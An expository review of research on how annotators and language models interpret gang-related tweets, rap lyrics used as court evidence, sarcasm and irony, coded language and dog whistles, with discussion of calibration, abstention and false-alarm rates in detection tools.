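A year before the Genius study, researchers at Columbia University began working with local readers to interpret tweets. They wanted to help outreach workers in Chicago who look for quarrels online and try to calm them before anyone gets shot. *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (Patton, McKeown and colleagues, 2016) began with the Twitter accounts of Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old gang member who died in April 2014, and the people she communicated with most.

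The team hired two young men from a Chicago neighbourhood with high rates of violence to translate about 800 tweets. For each tweet, the men described their first reaction and the tone, then explained the language. Social-work researchers used these translations to develop a set of labels. They also looked at what had happened before a hostile post, who wrote it, whom it mentioned, and whether it was a joke or a rap lyric. In regular meetings, the two men explained terms that came up during labelling. The team also built a glossary by aligning tweets with Standard English versions. This glossary worked better for their classifier than Urban Dictionary or Wiktionary.

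*Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (Chang, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger dataset that the team produced later. Two annotators labelled each of about 3,000 tweets, and a group that included young people from the area reviewed the tweets on which the annotators disagreed. Before this review, kappa between the annotators was 0.94 for aggression. But if both annotators misread a tweet in the same way, it was not flagged for review. Local young people also answered questions about slang, but an annotator had to notice an unfamiliar meaning before asking about it.

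*Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (Blandfort, Patton and colleagues, 2018) compared outsiders with local readers more directly. Two social-work students and two local experts read 1,851 tweets containing images and labelled each one for aggression, loss and substance use. The experts were Black and Latino men and women who lived in the neighbourhoods and had links to violence-prevention programmes.

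Annotators agreed least on aggression. At least one annotator saw it in 457 tweets, but a majority saw it in only 185 of them, or 40%. The share was 78% for loss and 73% for substance use. These percentages cover all the annotators, so they include disagreements among the students and among the experts.

The researchers went through 10% of the disputed tweets with the experts to find out why the experts and students had differed. Most often, an expert recognised someone in the photo and knew the person's reputation or gang, or knew that the person was dead or in prison. Less often, an expert recognised a place, such as a house where people sold drugs. The two groups also read hand signs differently. Experts sometimes saw more aggression than the students did because they knew that a sign insulted a particular gang. They considered raised middle fingers neutral, while the students found them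 disrespectful.

A student who doesn't know the person in a photo may have no reason to suspect that the caption is about a death. Neither training in language analysis nor a glossary will supply that knowledge. A language model has the same problem unless someone tells it who is in the picture or it can find out.

The researchers' method of combining labels could have passed some outsiders' misreadings on to their classifier. They treated a tweet as aggressive if even one annotator had marked it that way, because they wanted outreach workers to see every tweet that might matter. The middle-finger emoji was the text feature most strongly associated with aggression, so the classifier may have learned the students' reading of the gesture, although people may use the emoji differently from the gesture in photos.

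The experts' labels are probably the best reference readings available, but they are not explanations from the people who wrote the posts, who did not reply when the researchers tried to contact them for consent. As with reclaimed slurs, local readers may also disagree with one another.

### Adding context to the classifier

Chang and colleagues tested whether a classifier could make up for some of this missing knowledge by using an author's other tweets. Their labelled data contained 329 tweets expressing aggression, 734 expressing loss and 3,873 others. They also had about a million unlabelled tweets from the same social network.

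They first used the unlabelled tweets to learn *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent how people use each word. Among these young people, for example, *thirsty* could mean eager to do something, including to kill someone. The table compares embeddings from different sources by F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Source of the word embeddings | F1 for aggression | Average F1, three classes |
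|---|---|---|
| None (random starting values) | 29.3 | 62.9 |
| AAE tweets | 27.3 | 61.2 |
| Tweets from part of Chicago's South Side | 31.3 | 62.5 |
| Tweets from the same social network | 37.9 | 67.2 |

Each collection contained roughly a million tweets, so size doesn't explain the differences. General AAE tweets didn't help, and tweets from the area helped little if at all. A model that handles AAE well may therefore still misread posts from a particular group of friends and rivals.

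The researchers then added three kinds of context about each tweet:

- The first was an average of the embeddings from the author's tweets over the previous 90 days. A tweet from t days earlier had a weight of 2^(−t/22.5), so its influence halved about every three weeks.
- To capture recent mood, they also gave the classifier scores for words associated with aggression and loss. The scores covered the author's own tweets from the previous two days and other users' retweets of the author in that time.
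- If the tweet mentioned or retweeted another user, the classifier also received an average of the language in tweets that had involved both people.

| Type of tweet | F1 without context | F1 with context |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 38.2 | 42.0 |
| Loss | 74.3 | 75.9 |
| Other | 91.0 | 91.5 |
| Average | 67.9 | 69.8 |

The improvement was statistically significant but small. The precision and recall figures imply that the classifier found about 135 of the 329 aggressive tweets without context and about 153 with it. It wrongly flagged about 245 other tweets in both cases. Even with context, it missed over half of the aggressive tweets.

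The classifier needed context to label one tweet about "smokin on Dat DMoney" correctly. An outsider would probably think the tweet was about drugs. The annotators labelled it aggressive because DMoney was a dead member of a rival gang. No one gave the classifier that fact directly, so it probably relied on hostile language in the author's earlier tweets. It could reach the right label this way without identifying DMoney as a dead rival.

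Photos also provided useful context. In Blandfort and colleagues' experiment, a score for how well the classifier ranked tweets by aggression rose from 0.42 with text alone to 0.53 with text and images. Guessing scored about 0.26. But their system could detect only that a photo contained a person, a gun or a hand gesture. It couldn't identify the person, and the students had most often differed from the experts because they couldn't either.

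These systems are much less capable than current language models, which can process a whole conversation and explain how they interpret it. Their classifiers produced scores that could have served as a measure of confidence, but neither study reported calibration or let the classifier pass doubtful tweets to a local reader. Collecting the extra context also carries risks, and Chang and colleagues warn that such tools could reduce privacy and increase police involvement in already marginalised communities.

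### Rap lyrics in court

Courts already have to settle disputes between people over what rap lyrics mean, and the consequences can be severe. Between 2020 and 2023, prosecutors in England and Wales used drill and rap lyrics as evidence against 252 defendants, according to a BBC count cited in *Violent Music is Not Evidence of Violent Crime* (Overton, 2026). The count does not show how many of the defendants were convicted or how much the lyrics mattered.

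London's Metropolitan Police defends the practice by saying that some musicians reveal real information about violent crimes. Overton, who runs the charity Action on Armed Violence, accepts part of this argument. A lyric might contain a detail that only the killer could know, or a threat that someone then carries out. Even then, a reader also has to know which details were public, when the artist wrote the song and what happened afterwards.

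Overton objects to using songs to show what kind of person the defendant is. Drill is threatening by design, and its performers may exaggerate or borrow someone else's reputation. He also suspects that lyrics carry more weight when other evidence is weak. The campaign group Art Not Evidence wants the law to presume that creative work is inadmissible. In June 2026, the legal think tank JUSTICE began a project with the University of Oxford and United Borders to discourage the use of rap as evidence (So, 2026, *Legal thinktank initiates watershed project discouraging rap’s use as criminal evidence*).

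Overton also cites his charity's comparison of five musical cultures, which found no evidence that the music's arrival or popularity led to more gun killings. That finding is relevant to whether drill causes violence, but it does little to show whether a particular line describes a real crime.

A Texas court faced that question in July 2026. Prosecutors accuse the Dallas rapper Yella Beezy (Markies Conway) of paying a gunman to kill his rival Mo3 in November 2020. They argued that his lyrics referred to a bounty on Mo3 and later celebrated his death, as Paul (2026) reports in *Judge Allows Some Yella Beezy Songs In Mo3 Murder Trial*. Conway's lawyers dispute the allegations and said he was playing a character.

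Both sides also called witnesses at a three-day hearing, according to The Source's *Judge Rules Rap Lyrics Admissible in Yella Beezy's Capital Murder Trial* (2026). Prosecution witnesses said that lines in two songs matched real events and implied a murder for hire. Erik Nielson, a co-author of *Rap on Trial*, testified for the defence that rappers often use exaggerated personas and staged rivalries to sell music.

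Judge Chika Anyiam allowed three of the nine songs, one of them by Mo3. She also admitted a 2019 interview with Conway, but excluded a video he streamed on Instagram on the day of the killing.

The two sides could agree on what every word of a song means and still disagree about whether it describes something that happened. A reader might be 95% confident that a verse is about a bounty but have little idea whether anyone offered one. A model explaining the verse would need to give a separate confidence for each claim. If it gave only the 95%, a user could easily mistake that for the probability that someone offered a bounty.

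Jurors heard some of Conway's lyrics at the trial of the accused gunman, Kewon White (FOX 4, *MO3 Trial*, 2026), and found White guilty of capital murder in September (Duke, *Dallas rapper Yella Beezy to go on trial*, 2026). That verdict doesn't establish what the lyrics meant or whether Conway paid for the killing. The judge postponed Conway's own trial, which was due to begin on 14 September (Duke, *Yella Beezy’s Dallas murder-for-hire trial delayed after lawyers request more time*, 2026).

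## In-group irony: when outsiders cannot tell and readers disagree

Readers can disagree about whether a joke made inside a group is sincere, just as listeners can disagree about whether a rapper means a line. One tweet dismisses a video as part of a big conspiracy and adds "theyve been faking the moon landings for years". Its author was mocking conspiracy theorists, but someone who doubts the landings could post the same words sincerely. People who know what the author and the audience believe can usually tell which is meant, but an outsider can't tell from the words alone.

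Other ironic posts depend on knowledge of an event. A second tweet thanks a writer for "being so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings". Its author later explained that the writer had embarrassed them in front of a large audience. A reader who wasn't there has little reason to doubt that the thanks are sincere. Both tweets come from a collection that Oprea and Magdy (2019) describe in *iSarcasm*.

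Sometimes the missing context is the previous message. In *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context*, Ghosh, Fabbri and Muresan (2018) give the example of a user who feels "really great about flying" after reading that window shades stay open at take-off so that people can see a fire. They also cite a 2014 study by Wallace and colleagues, who let annotators ask for more context before labelling Reddit comments. A simple classifier often failed on the comments for which annotators had asked for context. A model that also asked in those cases could have avoided many of the classifier's mistakes.

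The sarcasm task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) was designed to leave out such cases. It draws on 64,666 Reddit comments, many of which make sense only with a linked image or article. To get items that readers could understand on their own, the designers kept only longer comments with a reply, which left 679. A high score on this task is therefore little evidence of how a model handles missing context.

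### Intended and perceived irony

*Intended* irony is what the author says was meant ironically, while *perceived* irony is what readers take to be ironic. Many researchers do not sharply distinguish irony from sarcasm. Most earlier datasets relied on readers' labels or on hashtags such as #sarcasm.

Oprea and Magdy instead asked each Twitter user for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. The users also explained the sarcasm and reworded the sarcastic tweet sincerely. After quality checks, the collection had 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 non-sarcastic ones. Three other people labelled each tweet in a test set, and their majority vote set the readers' label.

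| Author's label | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere. Their F1 score was 0.616. F1 is the same whichever set of labels is treated as correct, so a model that labeled every tweet as its author intended would also score only 0.616 against the readers' labels.

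Which label is right depends on the task. Someone translating a friend's message needs the intended meaning, while a moderator may care more about how an audience will take a post. When these readers saw sarcasm in a tweet, they were right about the author's intention only 55% of the time, so a system that judges intention from how a tweet looks to readers should have limited confidence.

Authors' labels can also be wrong, because people can misremember an old tweet or falsely claim they were joking. People who use dog whistles have a particular reason to make that claim.

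Sarcasm detectors of the time had F1 scores of up to 0.874 on older collections, but the best reached only 0.364 on iSarcasm. A program that called every tweet sarcastic would have scored about 0.32. Part of the drop comes from the smaller share of sarcastic tweets in iSarcasm, about one in five compared with half in some older collections, which lowers F1 even for an equally good detector.

The older collections may also have contained an unusual kind of sarcasm. In one, annotators read tweets without their hashtags and judged that 58% of those that had been tagged were not sarcastic. Some of these tweets were merely about sarcasm. In others, the author may have added the tag because readers would miss the joke without it.

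### Results from 2025 and 2026

Training on authors' labels doesn't solve the problem in general. In *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, Yi, Xia and Long (2025) trained small language models on one irony collection and tested them on another. RoBERTa scored 0.78 when trained and tested on iSarcasm, but only 0.35 to 0.60 when iSarcasm was paired with any of the five other collections.

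Yi and colleagues also designed prompts for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. One prompt asked for the probability that a text was ironic. A probability of 0.7 or more counted as "ironic", and that answer was combined with the answers from two other prompts by majority vote, so 71% and 99% had the same effect on the final label.

According to *RAM-SD* (2026), evaluations have found that large language models are the best sarcasm detectors so far but are sensitive to the prompt and have trouble with cultural nuance. Even mainstream television dialogue can be hard for them. In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked five models to sort 690 lines into seven types of sarcasm or "not sarcastic". Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning scored highest, at 57.1%. The published figures imply that a program that always answered "not sarcastic" would have scored about 51%.

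Claude recognised 91% of the non-sarcastic lines but only 33% of the deadpan ones. When Gao and colleagues told it to compare the emotion of a line with that of its context, it recognised 50% of the deadpan lines but only 66% of the non-sarcastic ones. They report that models often chose "not sarcastic" or "deadpan" when uncertain. None of the labels meant "can't tell", and the models had no access to the actors' tone of voice.

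*Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* (2025) tested 12 models on 2,409 combinations of text and image and included a neutral option, which the models often chose. They also tended to read posts literally unless the prompt suggested otherwise. A neutral answer helps a user only if the model chooses it for posts that are unclear. A model can also read an in-joke literally without expressing doubt.

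*BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) compared three varieties of English, using Reddit comments from Australian, British and Indian forums. Native speakers labelled the comments, and the researchers trained nine models on each variety. The table shows the models' average F1 for sarcasm, calculated over both sarcastic and non-sarcastic comments. The last column is estimated from the published percentages.

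| Variety | Average F1 | Agreement between two annotators (kappa) | Sarcastic comments used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.62 | 0.47 | About 740 |
| British | 0.58 | 0.63 | About 220 |
| Indian | 0.56 | 0.51 | About 220 |

Srirag and colleagues emphasise that the models did worst on Indian English, but the scores for British and Indian English are almost equal, and those two sets contained about the same number of sarcastic examples. The larger gap with Australian English may therefore come mostly from the amount of training data. Mistral Small and a much older multilingual model shared the highest average, 0.68, ahead of the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B.

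### Confidence on implicit hate speech

These experiments measured accuracy, not confidence. The closest test of confidence used implicit hate speech, which expresses contempt indirectly, so readers also have to infer what the writer meant. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaMA-2-7b, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5 Turbo on statements from three collections. Half the statements were hateful, and none contained profanity.

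LLaMA and Mixtral flagged many harmless statements in two of the collections. The researchers attribute this to mentions of sensitive groups and topics, as in "vandals target black women Maryland home", which only describes a news event. With one multiple-choice prompt, Mixtral flagged almost everything in the Latent Hatred collection. It found 99.5% of the hateful statements, but only 52% of the statements it flagged were hateful. GPT-3.5's errors were more balanced, with slightly more hateful statements missed than harmless ones wrongly flagged.

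The researchers measured confidence by asking for a percentage, checking agreement across several prompts, and using token probabilities. The table gives AUROC followed by ECE on Latent Hatred, the hardest of the three collections.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7b | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral-8x7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.57 / 0.08 | 0.58 / 0.05 | 0.50 / 0.08 |
| Agreement | 0.59 / 0.17 | 0.58 / 0.17 | 0.53 / 0.21 |
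| Token probability | 0.64 / 0.15 | 0.67 / 0.15 | 0.65 / 0.05 |

Some of the ECE figures are low only because the models' confidence happened to be close to their overall accuracy. Mixtral's token probabilities were mostly between 50% and 70% on this collection, and it was right 61% of the time, but the probabilities were still a poor guide to which answers were right. Each method produced scores in much the same range on easy and hard collections, so the method with the lowest ECE changed from one collection to another.

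Some of this bunching may have come from the models copying the examples in the prompt. The six worked examples had confidences of 60%, 70% or 90%, with an average of 73%, and the models' stated confidence on Latent Hatred was mostly between 70% and 80%. All three models are also very old. The newer models that Ibrahim and Zaki tested were often much better calibrated on annotation tasks, though not on Indian English.

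### When readers disagree

Computing ECE requires knowing which answers are right, and with irony there may be no single right answer. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) describes EPIC, an irony collection in which 74 annotators from five English-speaking countries labelled 3,000 pairs of posts and replies. According to *Perspectives in Play* (2025), annotators disagreed on 66% of the items.

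Suppose 6 of 10 informed readers call a post ironic. A forecast of 60% matches those readers, while 95% is too high. But if a researcher reduces the ten answers to the majority label, "ironic", the 95% forecast gets the better score. The table applies to a test set made up entirely of such posts.

| Forecast for every post | ECE against majority labels | Gap from the share of readers |
|---|---|---|
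| 60% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The comparison has to be made post by post. If everyone agreed that 60 of 100 posts were ironic and 40 sincere, a constant forecast of 60% would match the overall average but be wrong about every post.

Predicting how readers will judge a text is also different from predicting what its author meant. If the author meant the thanks for the book signing ironically but all ten readers took it as sincere, a model that predicted 0% irony would match the readers' judgements exactly and be wrong about the author. A model's output should therefore specify whether its percentage describes the readers' judgements or the author's intention.

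*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to predict how readers' labels would split. Its irony data covered 18,778 exchanges in nine languages, with about five readers each. The best system, a language model trained on other collections with a lot of disagreement, had an average distance of 0.422 from the readers' labels. That distance counts the error on both "ironic" and "not ironic", so the predicted share of readers choosing "ironic" was off by about 21 percentage points on average. Always predicting the most common split gave 0.518, or about 26 points.

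Each exchange had only about five readers, so even a perfect forecast could easily miss by 17 points. The winning system may therefore have been closer to the best possible result than it appears from its score.

Teams also tried to predict how each individual reader would label an exchange. The best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, while always guessing the most common label was wrong 31.6% of the time. No other team did significantly better than that guess. The winning team found that examples of a reader's earlier labels helped a lot, while age, gender and similar details made almost no difference. Such details are a poor guide to whether someone belongs to the group that shares a joke. The test included only readers whose earlier labels were available, so it doesn't show how well the systems would predict the labels of a new reader.

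### Using disagreement to abstain

Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, use annotators' disagreement to decide when a classifier should abstain. For hate speech, their method works as follows:

1. A classifier trained on majority labels gives the probability that a post is hateful.
2. Small networks, each trained to imitate one annotator who had labelled over 2,000 posts, predict how those annotators would judge it. Combining the predictions gives an estimated split.
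3. The system measures the distance between the classifier's probability and this split. In the most successful versions, it also adds the entropy of the classifier's output, which is highest at 50%.
4. If the total is above a threshold, the system abstains.

This example uses the simplest of their distance measures, the difference between the two probabilities, and natural logarithms for entropy.

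| Classifier: hateful | Estimated share of annotators | Distance | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system would answer only in the first case. In the third, the classifier matches the annotators exactly, but the system can output only one label, so abstaining makes sense. The real system abstained, for example, on the post "Men r trash tho right", which could be a joke or real contempt.

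On posts similar to its training data, the method did about as well as abstaining when the classifier's own confidence was low. At 90% accuracy, coverage was 69.8% with the new method and 69.3% with the simpler one. The new method did better on unfamiliar collections, raising AUROC from 0.56 to 0.82 on one of them, HateCheck. These gains are probably optimistic, because Khurana and colleagues report results for the group of annotators that worked best on each new collection.

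They also tried the method on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using data with 100 labels per item. At 90% accuracy, coverage rose from 8% to as much as 36%, though the test had only 312 items. Few collections of community speech have close to 100 labels per post, and the researchers did not test the method on irony.

### Insiders in the minority

Khurana and colleagues object that majority voting removes minority voices. If three insiders recognise a post as a joke and seven outsiders take it seriously, the majority label is "sincere", which is wrong. Keeping the full split labels the post 30% ironic, which is better, but it makes the post look ambiguous when everyone with the relevant knowledge agrees that it is a joke.

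Their own method has a similar weakness. It imitates people who labelled many posts, and those people may not be insiders. If most of them miss a joke, and the classifier has learned from labels by people like them, the classifier and the imitated annotators will agree on the wrong reading. The distance will be small, and the system will answer with confidence. The method can detect when the annotators it imitates disagree, but not when nearly all of them lack the same context.

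One remedy is to report each group's labels separately. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a collection of tweets about Brexit in which three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people labelled each tweet for hate speech. If all three immigrants called a tweet hateful and the other three people did not, the pooled share would be 50%, which could be mistaken for uncertainty among all six. Separate shares of 100% and 0% would show that the two groups read the tweet differently.

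A model could then forecast the insiders' share by itself. Insiders also disagree among themselves, as they do over reclaimed slurs, so the share will often fall between 0% and 100%. Measuring it takes more than three people, because three can only give 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

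## Coded language: extremist jargon, disguised reviews and a police translation tool

Writers use *coded language* to convey a meaning to insiders that outsiders or automatic filters miss. Some Chinese-speaking customers, for example, leave bad reviews on Google Maps that look harmless to everyone else. One review reads "Newspaper eat". The Chinese for "not tasty", *bu hao chi*, sounds like *bao chi* when said quickly, and *bao* can mean newspaper.

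Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, distinguish coded language from dialect, which can confuse outsiders even though its speakers aren't disguising anything. Even two native Chinese speakers with training in linguistics found the two hard to tell apart, and they disagreed mainly over regional spellings that looked like codes. One suspected code was an ordinary Beijing expression for pulling strings. A model that mistakes dialect for code treats someone's normal speech as an attempt to hide something.

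Coded language also changes once outsiders learn it. Wan and colleagues observe that funny or memorable codes spread, but become less secret as more people understand them, so users have to invent new ones. A glossary can therefore go out of date quickly.

A *dog whistle* is coded language with an innocent public meaning and a second, often hateful, meaning for insiders. People who use one deliberately create the problem in the kitchen example.

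### Detection and decoding

*Detection* means noticing that a text is coded, and *decoding* means working out what it means. "Newspaper eat" makes so little sense as a review that a reader who knows no Chinese might suspect a hidden meaning without being able to find it. A model in that position should report that the wording is probably coded but that it can't decode the meaning.

A model that does offer a meaning needs a separate confidence for each step, as it would when explaining a rap verse. If it assigns an 80% probability to a phrase being coded and, assuming the phrase is coded, a 45% probability to the decoding being correct, its confidence in the whole reading should be 0.80 × 0.45, or 36%.

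Early work on language models and dog whistles focused on decoding. According to *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025), Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of about 300 dog whistles in 2023 and asked a model for their hidden meanings. The model did better when the prompt explained what a dog whistle was. Mendelsohn's team used only five real examples to test whether the model could recognise dog whistles in context, and called for a larger test.

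### Extremist in-group language

De Kock and colleagues ran a much larger test of both skills. They collected 19.4 million posts, up to November 2024, from the misogynist forum Incels and the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. A statistical method picked out 3,050 words from each forum that were likely to be distinctive. Doctoral researchers who study these groups then judged whether someone's use of each word elsewhere would make that person seem more likely to belong to the community. They accepted 1,401 words from Incels and 399 from Stormfront. Only one expert labelled each full list.

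Seven open-weight models classified the same words. Llama 3.3 70B did best, with an F1 score of 80.0% on Incels and 64.4% on Stormfront. A program that accepted every word would score about 63% on Incels and 23% on Stormfront, so Llama's Stormfront score is arguably more impressive. Many of the Incels words also share a few recognisable parts, and without those words the best Incels score fell to 71.0%.

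When given example posts, the models found more in-group words, but most also flagged more ordinary words. De Kock and colleagues suggest this happened because the prompt included the source of the posts. A police tool could likewise flag too many ordinary words if its prompt identifies a chat as a suspect's.

For decoding, Llama 3.3 defined 300 in-group words from each forum under several conditions, and the experts marked its answers. It got 44.7% of the Incels words right when the prompt gave only the word and an explanation of in-group language, and 90.3% when the prompt had fuller instructions and ten posts containing the word. With ten posts, it got only 73.5% of the Stormfront words right, perhaps because that forum relies more on acronyms and symbols, whose meanings are hard to infer from context. Context could also mislead the model, since all ten posts for one word with a coded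 sense happened to use the ordinary sense.

Some words were easy to recognise as jargon, but their meaning was hard to work out. For example, the ending *-cel*, as in *incel*, marks a new word as forum jargon, but Llama sometimes misread the ending as a reference to excelling.

Decoding errors can conceal a threat. One Incels post used the forum's terms for suicide and mass murder to describe a film. Llama translated them as forming romantic relationships and "experiencing extreme emotional distress or rage", with no sign of doubt. In a few other cases the models declined to define a term, but they cited hate speech as the reason rather than a lack of knowledge.

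Developers often filter toxic text out of training data, so a model may not learn the vocabulary it needs to understand such posts. De Kock and colleagues therefore tried *domain adaptation*, which means training a model further on text from the setting where it will be used. They trained XLM-T, a small multilingual model, on about 9 million posts from each forum, then fine-tuned it to rate how radical a text was and how urgently someone should intervene.

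| Extra training data | F1, urgency | F1, level of radicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 56.4 |
| Incels | 68.1 | 59.6 |
| Stormfront | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| Both forums | 66.7 | 60.0 |

Training the model on a related labelling task at the same time raised the best scores to 69.0 and 62.1. Incels posts helped even though the labelled texts were mainly jihadist and alt-right, so the model may have learned a general style of extremist writing more than any particular code. The model also outputs only a label, so these gains don't show that domain adaptation improves decoding.

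### Disguised reviews

Wan and colleagues' collection contains 7,744 Chinese reviews of US businesses, 900 of them coded. They sorted the codes into seven types:

- sound-alike characters that form a real phrase
- sound-alike characters that don't form a real phrase
- letters or phonetic symbols in place of characters
- emoji in place of words
- characters or symbols that look like the intended ones
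- sound-alikes that cross between languages
- ciphers, where the whole sentence looks like nonsense.

Some of these codes hide nothing important. The most common one, with 102 uses, replaces an everyday grammatical word with a similar-sounding character to sound playful and cute.

Five models had to say whether each review was coded.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77% | 79% | 0.78 |
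| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 92% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 80% | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 43% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 68% | 0.46 |

DeepSeek and Gemini had almost the same F1 score but made different errors. Gemini missed 8% of the coded reviews, but a third of the reviews it flagged were not coded. DeepSeek raised fewer false alarms but missed 21% of the coded reviews.

These recall figures are probably higher than models would achieve on codes in general. Wan and colleagues found most of the coded reviews by searching for codes they already knew, adding any new ones to their list and searching again. Codes that nobody recognised were never included in the test, so missing them could not lower a model's recall.

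A second experiment comes closer to measuring understanding. The models predicted each reviewer's star rating, first from the coded review as written, then with the coded words masked, and finally with their meaning written out. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better, and a model that was always off by one star would score 1.

| Model | Code as written | Code masked | Code decoded |
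|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Qwen and Llama did better with a blank in place of the coded words, which suggests that the words' literal meaning misled them. If they had detected that they couldn't decode those words and ignored them, their predictions would probably have improved. DeepSeek did much worse with a blank, so it evidently got useful information from the code. Writing out the meaning didn't improve its predictions any further.

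### Finding the coded words

Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested newer models on 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts in English, written between October 2025 and May 2026. Two annotators marked every coded phrase and found at least one in 44.8% of the posts. This share is high because the researchers deliberately included many posts with likely code words.

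The models had to say whether each post was coded and mark the coded phrases. Firoozfar and colleagues also wrote a guide to 11 ways of encoding meaning. The last two columns show results with this guide added to the prompt.

| Model | Posts classified correctly, no guide | Posts classified correctly, with guide | Coded phrases found | Marked phrases that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 62.3% | 70.7% |
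| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 66.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% | 58.9% | 71.3% |

The models were worse at finding the phrases than at classifying the posts, even though a rough overlap with the annotators' marking counted as a match. One reason is that coded posts contained almost two coded phrases on average, and a model had to notice only one to classify the post correctly. A model could also flag the right post because of the wrong words, leaving a human reviewer to check an innocent phrase. The study didn't ask the models what the phrases meant.

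The guide helped on Chinese too, but the results were uneven. On 800 reviews from Wan and colleagues' collection, Sonnet 4.6 was right 80.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 70.0%. Judging from the published averages, GPT-5.4 caught about 42% of the coded reviews, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini had caught 80% in Wan and colleagues' test. The two tests used different samples and different prompts. Wan and colleagues gave their models examples of Chinese codes, whereas Firoozfar and colleagues didn't adapt their guide to Chinese.

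None of these studies measured the models' confidence or invited them to answer that a text was coded but that they couldn't decode it.

### When most alarms are false

A detector may leave someone in danger by missing a coded threat, or put an innocent person under suspicion by treating their speech as coded. Its *sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of coded messages that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of innocent messages that it does not flag.

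Suppose that both are 85% and that 1% of 10,000 messages are coded:

1. Of the 100 coded messages, the detector flags 85 and misses 15.
2. Of the 9,900 innocent messages, it leaves 8,415 alone and flags 1,485.
3. It therefore flags 1,570 messages, and only 85 of them, or 5.4%, are coded.

In general, if p is the share of messages that are coded, the chance that a flagged message is coded is

P(coded | flagged) = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

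The same detector can perform very well in a test and poorly in use, because test sets usually contain a much higher share of coded messages than ordinary traffic does. The first row below uses a share close to the one in Firoozfar and colleagues' test. The last row uses the share from Wan and colleagues' manual check of 5,391 Chinese restaurant reviews, 19 of which were coded.

| Share of messages that are coded | Coded messages flagged, per 10,000 | Innocent messages flagged, per 10,000 | Share of flags that are right |
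|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3,825 | 825 | 82% |
| 1% | 85 | 1,485 | 5% |
| 0.35% | 30 | 1,495 | 2% |

The models' actual results give similar figures. GPT-5.4's averages on the English posts imply a sensitivity of about 77% and a specificity of about 90%. About 87% of its flags on the test posts were correct, but if only 1% of posts were coded, that share would fall to about 7%.

Gemini's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the uncoded Chinese reviews. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 320 uncoded restaurant reviews while catching 17 or 18 of the 19 coded ones. The estimate of 320 is probably too high, because roughly 1,500 of the uncoded reviews in the test had been included for looking as if they might be coded.

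Confidence scores have the same problem. If a detector is calibrated on a test set where 45% of messages are coded, its scores will usually be too high where codes are rare. If the detector in the example displayed "85%" beside every flag, that score would be about 80 percentage points too high.

Specificity matters most when codes are rare. Raising it from 85% to 99% in the 1% example would cut false alarms from 1,485 to 99, and 46% of flags would be right. In practice, though, a stricter threshold would also miss more coded messages.

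Whether a 5% success rate is acceptable depends on how the flags are used. A moderator who reads every flagged message would find a coded one in about every 18, which may be worth the effort if the threats are serious. Automatically banning the senders would punish 1,485 people for innocent messages, if each came from a different person. Firoozfar and colleagues warn against using their method for automatic enforcement. Vulnerable people also use codes to discuss sensitive subjects safely, so even a correct flag doesn't show that a message is harmful, just as a reclaimed slur doesn't make a post hateful.

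### The Australian police prototype

The Australian Federal Police (AFP) want to use AI to interpret coded language in criminal investigations. Commissioner Krissy Barrett announced on 29 October 2025 that the force was working with Microsoft on a prototype for emojis and the slang of Generations Z and Alpha, roughly people born since the late 1990s. Barrett said the tool would look for "sadistic online exploitation" in encrypted communications and chat groups and help officers reach children sooner (Barrett, 2025, *National Press Club address by AFP Commissioner Krissy Barrett*).

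The networks that Barrett described groom victims, mostly girls, and force them to injure themselves or others. Police had identified 59 alleged offenders in Australia and made 12 arrests there and abroad. Missing a message could have terrible consequences, but victims and offenders share much of their slang with millions of uninvolved teenagers.

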